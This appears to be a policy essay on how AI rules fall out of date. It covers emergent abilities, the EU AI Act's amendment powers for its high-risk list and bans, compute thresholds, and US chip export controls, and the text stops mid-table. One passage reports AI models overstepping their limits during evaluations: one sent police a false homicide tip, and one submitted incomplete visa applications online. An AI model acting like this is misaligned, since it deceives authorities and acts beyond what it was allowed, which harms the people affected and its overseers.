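*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks, including arithmetic, on which smaller models did little better than chance while larger ones did well. It concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps often came from the way researchers scored the tasks.

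Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time completes the task in 0.1 percent of attempts. If its accuracy per step rises to 90 percent, it completes the task in 35 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent accuracy it completes the task in 90 percent of attempts. The model improves steadily at each step, but the ability seems to appear almost suddenly if we count only completed tasks. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the sudden jumps in scores became smooth curves.

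More recent measurements also depend on how performance is scored. Jaffe and Sherburn found a sharp break in December 2025 in how much computing a model needed to match the expert, but no significant break in the quality of the same models' final results. One likely reason is that scores flatten towards the end of an attempt, so a model that does slightly better overall can reach the expert's score many hours sooner.

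If a dangerous act requires ten correct steps, the public is at risk only when a model can do all ten, so the risk can rise suddenly even if the model improves smoothly at each step. Schaeffer's result is useful in practice because scoring each step separately can give a warning before then. This makes capabilities more predictable only if someone has thought to test for them, and does little about the rest.

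### Capabilities and behaviour discovered late

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed, among other risks, the danger that its models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. If a capability doubles every three months, it more than doubles in sixteen weeks, so a delay of that length uses up much of the time that an early warning is supposed to provide.

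People can look at the same public evidence and still be unsure whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's assessment that the company had already met it.

People can also discover a model's behaviour late. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models during evaluations and internal use. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarises news coverage, one model had given the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and Claude had also submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. A rule requiring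 tests before release would not have prevented actions that happened during the tests.

### When a restriction outlives its reason

Restrictions can go out of date too. If legislators had timed new restrictions to the capabilities that *AI 2027* predicted for 2025, some would have come too early.

A restriction can also make sense at first and then lose its purpose. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, although it did not consider this good enough to use alone.

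OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, so the lack of evidence of misuse did not prove that GPT-2 was safe. But withholding the model achieved less after August, when the researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a replication. OpenAI could end the restriction as soon as it changed its mind. If a statute had banned publishing models of that size, OpenAI would have had to wait for legislators to repeal it, even though anyone could already download the replica.

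## Why can the European Commission amend the high-risk list but not the list of bans?

The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to amend the high-risk list but not the list of bans. The EU's legislature, made up of Parliament and the Council, chose this arrangement, but the EU treaties limited its freedom to choose differently.

### What the treaty reserves for the legislature

Delegated acts are based on Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), which allows a law to give the Commission power over "certain non-essential elements" of that law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. The essential elements stay with the legislature.

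The treaty does not define "essential". According to Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament's work, Parliament said in a resolution that the Commission may receive power only over parts the legislature does not consider essential. This would leave Parliament and the Council largely free to decide what counts as essential. They could have treated the general standard for banning an AI practice as essential and the individual entries on the list of bans as details, and let the Commission add entries.

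Judges might not have accepted a law that let the Commission amend the list of bans. Courts can review both the law that delegates a power and the acts the Commission adopts under it, as Chamon explains in *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (2018). In 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under a delegated power. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, and the Court held that powers interfering so far with fundamental rights required a decision by the legislature. The case concerned an older system of delegation, but den Heijer and Tauschinsky argue in *Where human rights meet administrative law* (2013) that Article 290 gave the question of limits on delegation new relevance.

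A ban on an AI practice also interferes with rights. When the legislature banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, it acknowledged that the ban restricted freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defended it as proportionate (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law). A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

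Adding a use to the high-risk list interferes less than banning it, because companies may still sell the product if they meet the requirements. The treaty therefore explains much of the difference between the two lists. But because the Act gives the Commission no power to add bans, no court has had to decide whether a narrow power to do so would be lawful.

### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 97 of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, lists fourteen delegated powers, including those over the high-risk list, technical documentation and the compute threshold for general-purpose models. It does not list Article 5, which contains the bans.

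The procedure is the same for all fourteen powers. The Commission consults experts named by each member state, adopts the act, and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

A delegated act therefore takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas a new law needs both to vote for it. Blocking a delegated act is also fairly hard. Under Article 290, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who don't vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments.

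The Commission received its power to amend the high-risk list for five years from 1 August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but any high-risk uses the Commission had added through delegated acts already in force would stay on the list, and only new legislation could then remove them.

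### Adding takes less proof than removing

The Commission's main powers over high-risk systems differ in what it has to show.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7(1) | Add or modify a high-risk use | The use falls within one of eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed |
| Article 7(3) | Remove a high-risk use | It no longer poses any significant risk, and removal would not lower the overall level of protection |
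| Article 6(6) | Add or modify a ground on which a listed system escapes the requirements | Concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk |
| Article 6(7) | Delete such a ground | Concrete and reliable evidence that deletion is necessary to maintain protection |
| Article 2(13), added in 2026 | Limit requirements for AI in certain regulated products | Product law protects people at least as well, and the limit would not reduce the Act's overall level of protection |

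The Commission must compare a new use with those already on the list before adding it, but it can remove a use only if the risk is no longer significant. Suppose officials could score risk from 0 to 10, the least risky use on the list scored 6, and any score of 3 or more counted as significant. A new use that scored 4 could not join the list, but a listed use whose score fell from 7 to 4 would have to stay. If the Commission then compared new uses with that entry, additions might become easier.

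The criteria in Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* also make it easier to justify adding uses to the high-risk list. The Commission must consider how widely people use a system, how vulnerable they are, and how much harm and good it could do. It can rely on "significant concerns" backed by, for example, documented allegations, without waiting for proof of actual harm. Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

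Article 7 is less clear about whether the Commission may narrow an entry without meeting the stricter test for removal. The power to "modify" an entry comes under the test for additions, and the wording does not say that a modification must widen the entry, so the Commission could argue that it only has to meet the test for additions. Opponents could reply that narrowing an entry removes some systems from the list, so the stricter test should apply.

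Article 6 exempts some systems on the high-risk list from the requirements, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission needs "concrete and reliable" evidence to create or delete an exemption. It is never required to create one, but it must delete one if the evidence shows that this is necessary. Under Article 6(8), no change to the exemptions may lower the overall level of protection.

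Article 2(13) requires the Commission to loosen the rules for AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which already have their own safety laws. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where companies can skip AI Act requirements that duplicate those laws. The Commission has no comparable deadline for adding a high-risk use. In principle, people lose no protection, because the product law must already provide it, but much will depend on how the Commission decides that two sets of requirements are equivalent. The final law requires the Commission to set these limits through delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* had reported that they would come through implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto.

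Tightening and loosening the high-risk rules require different proof, but both need the same agreement and take the same minimum time. The Commission can tighten the rules only within the eight existing areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement, and only the legislature can add another area.

### The first annual review

Article 112 requires the European Commission to review the high-risk list and the bans once a year. The first report came out on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had asked the member states for their views, run a public consultation and analysed reports of AI incidents.

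The Act provides a legal test for amending the high-risk list but none for the bans, so the Commission inferred one from the Act's purpose. Under that test, a new ban may be warranted if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and neither the existing bans nor other EU laws cover it.

In the consultation, about 20 percent of respondents proposed further high-risk uses, roughly twice the share that proposed further bans. These figures probably understate the demand for change, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have had no opinion on the bans. Companies sent 150 of the 547 responses, and civil-society organisations sent 56.

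The Commission took the incidents from an OECD database, which contained 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half were outside the scope of the AI Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. The Commission examined about 30 percent in detail, or roughly 1,100 incidents. About two-thirds of these concerned practices that were already banned or might deserve a ban, and the other third concerned areas on the high-risk list, which the Commission can amend. So most of the incidents that seemed most relevant related to the list of bans, which it cannot amend.

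The database is a weak basis for precise conclusions. It collects mostly incidents that the media covered, many of them outside Europe, and its summaries were often too short for the Commission to classify the incident. It does show what kinds of harm journalists were reporting.

The incident data were also almost a year old when the report came out. A capability that doubled every four months would have grown about eightfold in that time. The Commission understandably stopped collecting data early to leave time to analyze nearly 4,000 incidents, but a yearly review that relies on year-old data can miss a capability for close to two years.

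The clearest gap the Commission found in the bans concerned sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people. It also considered whether the bans should cover emotion recognition in migration control, AI that helps people write malware, and addictive design. In each case, it concluded that existing law seemed adequate or that there was too little evidence, and promised to keep monitoring the issue.

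The Commission proposed no change to the high-risk list either, although it could have amended that list itself. One member state and several other respondents worried about chatbots that offer mental health support. The Commission found that medical-device law covers some of these chatbots and that the bans on manipulation may cover the most harmful. Most of the others fit no existing high-risk entry. The Commission decided to collect more evidence "in the coming years". It reached similar conclusions about AI for debt collection and about gaps in the entries on insurance and tenant screening.

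As with the bans, member states wanted experience with the rules before changing the list, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. This is a reasonable objection to changing entries whose effects nobody has seen, but a weaker reason not to add a use that is already harming people, since the Act lets the Commission rely on documented concerns. The legislature has since postponed the high-risk rules, so member states will wait longer for that experience.

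### How two bans entered the law

The new bans were added to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the proposal did not change the list of bans, but several political groups in Parliament and several governments wanted to add intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise draft of 5 March, still lacked the recitals that justify the bans in the final law.

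Negotiators finalised the amendments on 7 May, as Schaefer reported in *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. The bans have applied since 2 December. So members of Parliament and governments had been pushing for the bans for months before the Commission published its review, and the review did not start the process.

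Just over a year passed between the Commission's proposal and the application of the bans, whereas the AI Act itself took more than three years from draft to signature (Smuha 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). The process was quick partly because a suitable bill, the Omnibus, was already under negotiation. Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, though Parliament and the Council can amend its proposals. Without the Omnibus, supporters of the bans would first have had to persuade the Commission to propose a law.

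The same law loosened the Act. It postponed the requirements for uses on the high-risk list by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. The legislature said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

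The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay. Under its plan, the requirements for listed uses would have started six months after it decided that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The Commission could have started the requirements before that date but not postponed them beyond it. The Council's March draft replaced this plan with fixed dates. The final law also has fixed dates, so only the legislature can now bring them forward or postpone them.

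The amendments treat machinery differently. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that correspond to the high-risk requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Schaefer therefore overstates the change in reporting that the amendments removed industrial applications from the high-risk requirements altogether.

The Commission could not have used a delegated act to postpone the requirements or move machinery to another law. Article 7's conditions limit how the Commission can change the high-risk list, but they do not bind the legislature. Parliament and the Council can loosen the Act whenever they agree, so Article 7 cannot guarantee that protections stay in place.

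### Has the Commission ever amended the high-risk list?

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to amend the high-risk list so far. Its May report proposed no amendment, and the Omnibus did not change the entries.

The Commission may not yet be able to use its power to amend the high-risk list. The Future of Life Institute says Article 7 starts to apply on 2 December 2027, because it belongs to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But Article 97 gives the Commission the power for an initial five-year term starting in August 2024, which suggests that the power already exists. If the later date is right, the Commission will have only about 20 months to use the power before that first term ends.

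The practical effect is similar on either reading. If the Commission started the quick procedure today, it could add a use to the list within months, but companies would not have to meet the requirements for that use until December 2027.

### Should the Commission be able to add bans?

The democratic argument for leaving bans to the legislature is that a ban leaves companies and users no lawful way to continue the practice, and often rests on a judgment about values. The Commission describes the banned practices as contrary to human dignity, equality and democracy. People can reasonably disagree about what those values require, so elected representatives should decide. If the Commission could add bans by delegated act, a veto would give Parliament some control, but a ban could take effect because too few members turned up to oppose it.

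Supporters of fixed bans also cite legal certainty for companies planning products, but the bans offer less certainty than they seem to, because their meaning can change without an amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission, in its 2025 guidelines, extends the bans to general-purpose AI systems, which Article 5 does not mention, and interprets "putting into service" to include in-house development. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice decides the final interpretation. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans on sexual images are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies must therefore obey these bans for more than five weeks before the guidelines can be final.

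A third argument is that putting the bans in statute protects them from lobbying. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised the AI Act in 2023 for carrying European values into a new era, but Schaefer reports that she more recently spoke of creating "a simple, innovation-friendly environment". If the Commission could repeal bans, companies might have lobbied it for repeals after this shift. But the legislature felt the same pressure and postponed the high-risk requirements, while keeping the original bans. This is some evidence that bans are politically harder to loosen, though most respondents to the consultation had not asked for repeals.

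In November 2021, while the Act was still a draft, more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, called for the list of bans to be updatable, as the high-risk list is. Their case is strongest where a new practice is plainly abusive and no suitable bill is pending.

For sexual deepfakes, such a power might have saved little time. If the Commission had adopted a ban by delegated act on the day of its May report, the ban could have entered into force on about 20 August, or 20 November if Parliament or the Council had extended the objection period. The actual bans applied from 2 December, between twelve days and three and a half months later. The time saved would have been shorter if the Commission had also given companies time to adapt, but could have been much longer if it had acted sooner or if the Omnibus had not been under negotiation.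 The Commission also rejected or deferred the other bans that respondents proposed, so giving it more power would not necessarily have produced more bans.

Opponents of an updatable list can reply that a Commission able to add bans might also remove them. The legislature could prevent this by granting only the power to add. But then the Commission could impose a mistaken ban within a few months, and only a new law could lift it, probably more than a year later. That might be acceptable for a practice with little legitimate use, such as generating sexual images of people against their will. For a capability with large benefits and uncertain risks, a mistaken ban would deprive people of those benefits until the new law passed.

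The new bans also show that a statute can partly keep up with technology without an amendment. The recitals tie the safeguards required of general-purpose image generators to the state of the art. As filters and other safeguards improve, a maker whose product was lawful in 2026 may have to upgrade it to keep it lawful. This works only for harms the legislature has already named.

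## How are compute thresholds updated, and what happens when they are not?

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, depend largely on a compute threshold that the European Commission can change. If a company trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Companies whose models fall below the threshold have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

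The threshold acts as both a restriction and a permission. A company needs the extra safeguards to release a model above the threshold in the EU, but not to release one below it, so lowering the number tightens the law and raising it loosens the law. Legislators could give the bans and the high-risk list different amendment procedures because they are separate lists, but the threshold is a single number.

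A threshold can also tighten or loosen while the number stays the same. It covers more models as computing budgets grow, but companies learn to build equally capable models with less computation, and some of those fall below it.

### How companies count operations

An operation here is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Companies can estimate the total number of operations from their hardware or from the model's design, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

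The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second but average 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

The design method estimates training compute from the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would put it just above. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both estimates, because a large gap between them may reveal an error or a false report.

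The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask companies to estimate training compute before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. A company that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Other companies must keep counting the compute they use, because the Commission treats any later training by the same company as part of the same model.

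Deciding what else to count is harder. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, are most concerned about distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. If the teacher took 3 × 10^25 operations and the new model takes 2 × 10^24, the new model is above the EU threshold only if the company counts the teacher's operations. Casper and his co-authors would count them, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 left out the cost of the model V3 was partly distilled from.

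They suggest not counting free, openly available resources, except those the company itself released shortly before development began. Without that exception, a company could publish its own half-finished model and treat it as free. They would also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety work cannot push a company over the threshold. Such accounting rules can change whether a model crosses the threshold, even if the threshold number stays the same.

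### Who can change the number

Under Article 51(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As with the high-risk list, the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 sets the same test for raising the threshold as for lowering it, whereas the Commission needs more proof to remove a high-risk use from the list than to add one.

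The test does not make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because companies can reach the same capability with less computation. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the leading models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the purpose is to single out the most advanced models, and that the Commission could also add further thresholds.

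The main American thresholds are ten times as high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, also uses 10^26 operations and a revenue test.

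President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report to the government. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that this number was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined a replacement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Who can raise or lower it | Has anyone done so? |
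|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Apparently not |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, advised by a state agency | Apparently not; the agency's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature | No; the 2026 amendment kept the number |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce or the president | No; the threshold ended with the order |

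Under each of these procedures, raising the threshold is as hard as lowering it, but the procedures differ in how many people must agree. The American order was the easiest to change, which also made it easy to undo, since one signature removed the whole reporting duty. In California, the agency that studies the threshold every year cannot act on its findings. *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California faced in implementing it.

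### Exceptions for individual models

The Commission can correct some misclassifications without changing the threshold. Under the procedure set out on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

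Both procedures favour tightening. A company that contests the presumption has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains. If the company wins, it must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

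When the Commission designates a model, the extra duties begin as soon as the Commission informs the company. The company can request a reassessment only after at least six months, and it must offer new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company has to wait another six months before asking again.

These exceptions also partly adjust to progress. The Commission's guidelines interpret "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, so a new model slightly above 10^25 operations has a better case for exemption in 2026 than it would have had in 2023. But companies present this case when they notify the Commission. Article 52 sets out no comparable procedure for a model that was among the most advanced when the Commission was notified and has since fallen behind. For such a model, a higher threshold may be the only practical way to escape the classification.

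### What an unchanged threshold does

Suppose a capability took 10^25 operations in 2024 and the computation it requires falls threefold a year. By 2026, a company can build an equally capable model with a ninth of the computation, about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, and have none of the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the table shows how much depends on it. Erben and colleagues say that experiments to measure efficiency gains are prohibitively expensive, and they ask whether the enforcement authorities could pay for some.

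| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^23 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| Fivefold | 4 × 10^23 | 2.9 years |

The last column matters because the Commission generally does not treat a model trained with less than 10^23 operations as general-purpose AI. A company could eventually build a model with the 2024 capability without having to meet even the documentation and copyright duties, although the guidelines make an exception for smaller models that are unusually versatile.

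Meanwhile, growing compute budgets push other models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A company that trained a model with 10^24 operations in 2024 and increased this 4.5-fold a year would use about 2 × 10^25 in 2026, twice the EU threshold. If its larger rivals increased theirs at the same rate, the company would have crossed the threshold without gaining on them.

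The threshold is now too low if its purpose is to find the few most advanced models. But if it is meant to cover every model above a certain capability, the law is right to include this company, because with threefold efficiency gains, the company's 2026 model would be as capable as one that took about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 2024.

When lawmakers settled on 10^25 in 2023, one threshold could serve both aims. Suppose compute budgets then grew fourfold a year for three years. A threshold that kept pace with them would have risen to 6.4 × 10^26 by the end of 2026, while one that kept covering the same capability would have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^23. The two would be some 1,700 times apart, so no single threshold could serve both aims. US limits on computer exports in the 1990s became outdated in a similar way, as ordinary computers got faster.

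The AI Act mostly supports a threshold that keeps up with the most advanced models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models. Erben and colleagues also favour this approach. They recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since regulators have limited staff and society may learn to defend itself against older capabilities.

But a model does not become safer when someone else builds a better one. If a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen in 2024, a cheaper model with the same ability is just as dangerous in 2026 unless defences have improved. Raising the threshold relies on improved defences, or on the Commission finding and designating the cheaper model in time. Designation may not suit such a model, since it requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

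### Why is the EU threshold still 10^25?

Pressure to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September on an update. In October, the Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

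The Commission's internal list of priorities for 2026, drawn up in February, included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating individual models. This is unfortunate if the Commission raises the threshold, because designation would then have to catch more of the dangerous models below it.

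Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. As of 27 July, the text of the Act still set the threshold at 10^25. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced enforcement from 2 August, mentioned no change. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one since.

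The procedure alone cannot explain this. If the Commission had adopted a delegated act when the study came out in October 2025, the new threshold could have been in force by April 2026, even if Parliament or the Council had extended the objection period. The Commission has also revised a threshold quickly before. Between opening a consultation in April 2025 and publishing its guidelines in July, it raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose AI to 10^23 after deciding that some of its smaller examples were research models that the Act was not meant to cover. Because the guidelines are non-binding, the Commission did not have to give Parliament or the Council time to object.

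Article 51 requires an update "when necessary" but sets no date for deciding whether one is necessary. The Commission can therefore put off that decision while it weighs a more accurate threshold against companies' wish for stable rules. California, by contrast, sets a yearly deadline for advice but none for legislators to act on it.

If the threshold is left too low, smaller companies have to carry out evaluations meant for the leading developers. The Commission must also answer each company that contests its classification, after letting the company see the file and respond, which leaves less time for the most dangerous models.

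A threshold that is too high could do more lasting damage. A company might release a dangerous model without a proper evaluation, and if it published the weights, the regulator could not recall the copies by designating the model later. A threshold that is somewhat too low seems easier to correct, provided the regulator has enough staff to examine the models that matter.

### Does training computation still measure capability?

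The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used in pretraining. Caputo argues that these relationships are becoming less useful to regulators. Companies can now improve a model by having it "reason", which means generating and checking many intermediate steps before it answers. This uses more computation for each question, but outside training, so a company could make a model more capable by letting it work longer while keeping it below the threshold.

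Caputo also expects that more companies would then be able to build leading models, so regulators would have to watch more than a few firms. Caputo based this argument partly on reports from late 2024 and early 2025 that large pretraining runs had disappointed their developers. AI's rapid progress since then is consistent with the argument, because Caputo thought capabilities might keep growing even if pretraining contributed less.

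Erben and colleagues agree that the link between pretraining and capability has weakened. They add that companies increasingly use one model's output to train another and update models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Any definition of training computation also gives companies a reason to design models that fall outside it.

Counting more of the computation used in training addresses part of this criticism. The EU and California both include training done after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its answers. If companies also count the computation used to generate training data, as Casper and his co-authors recommend, the total will cover much of the computation used to develop a reasoning model, but it will still exclude what the finished model uses to answer customers.

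The main defence of compute thresholds is that regulators have no better measure before a model exists. Companies can estimate training compute in advance, and outsiders can check it against cloud providers' records without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues still consider it the best proxy available at that stage. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. These are reasonable grounds for using a threshold to decide which models to examine, but weaker grounds for using one to decide, with no further check, which models are safe to leave alone.

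### What could supplement or replace a fixed number?

Researchers working with the Joint Research Centre have proposed measures other than compute. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that would classify models partly by how many people use them. This could catch a model that was cheap to train but influences millions of people, but not a dangerous one with few users. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but a company learns the scores only after training, and it might prefer low ones if high scores brought new duties.

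Another option is to regulate large developers instead of individual models. California's revenue test does this only in part. A company gets the heaviest duties only if it exceeds both the revenue limit and the compute threshold, so the revenue test can exempt companies but not add any. A rich company whose efficient models stay below 10^26 operations is not covered by the law. Casper and his co-authors recommend separate thresholds for computation and development cost, either of which would trigger the rules. A company would then gain less by replacing computer-generated training data, which uses a lot of computation, with data that it pays people to write.

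They also recommend updating thresholds every three or six months. Even a six-month cycle would be more frequent than the EU's annual review of the high-risk list, but a review changes nothing unless someone has to act on it. Legislators could require the Commission to adopt a new threshold or publish its reasons for keeping the old one, so that leaving it unchanged would at least be a deliberate decision.

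An automatic formula would remove the need for a decision each time the threshold changes. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. If that run took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If one company then used 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a competitor that had trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations would lose its extra duties even though its model had not changed. Erben and colleagues suggest the general growth trend as a steadier basis. This would limit the effect of any single company, but the threshold would still rise every year that budgets grew, no matter how cheap older capabilities became.

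## How do US controls on AI chips tighten and loosen?

US officials have revised their limits on AI chip exports at least five times since October 2022, whereas the European Commission has apparently left its compute threshold unchanged since the AI Act became law. Most of the US revisions tightened the controls and some loosened them, and the same statute let officials do either without consulting the public first.

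### One exemption for both directions

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, from these steps. BIS used this exemption in January 2026 to loosen the chip controls through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used it again in November for a rule that mostly tightened them.

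The Act also exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review. A company that has built data centres relying on a chip permission therefore generally cannot use that reliance to challenge a change of policy.

The one remaining check is the requirement in FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* that the president tell one Senate committee and one House committee in advance about any proposed amendment to the export regulations, and explain the reasons. The requirement applies equally to tightening and loosening, and it doesn't give the committees power to block the amendment.

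### What each tool can do

BIS can attach a licence requirement to a product, a destination, a buyer or a use. A licence exception lets companies export without applying if they meet set conditions. BIS also decides whether officials review applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case.

The presumption applied to licence applications matters even when the licence requirement stays the same. When BIS moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply if they have a real chance of approval.

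BIS has made most of its changes to the chip controls through interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Such a rule can last a long time despite its name. The first chip rule was an interim final rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) used another one to revise it a year later.

The quickest tool is an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company. The Commerce Department used this power on an Nvidia chip in 2025 and on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

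| Tool | Can it tighten? | Can it loosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | Yes, when BIS adds one | Yes, when BIS removes one |
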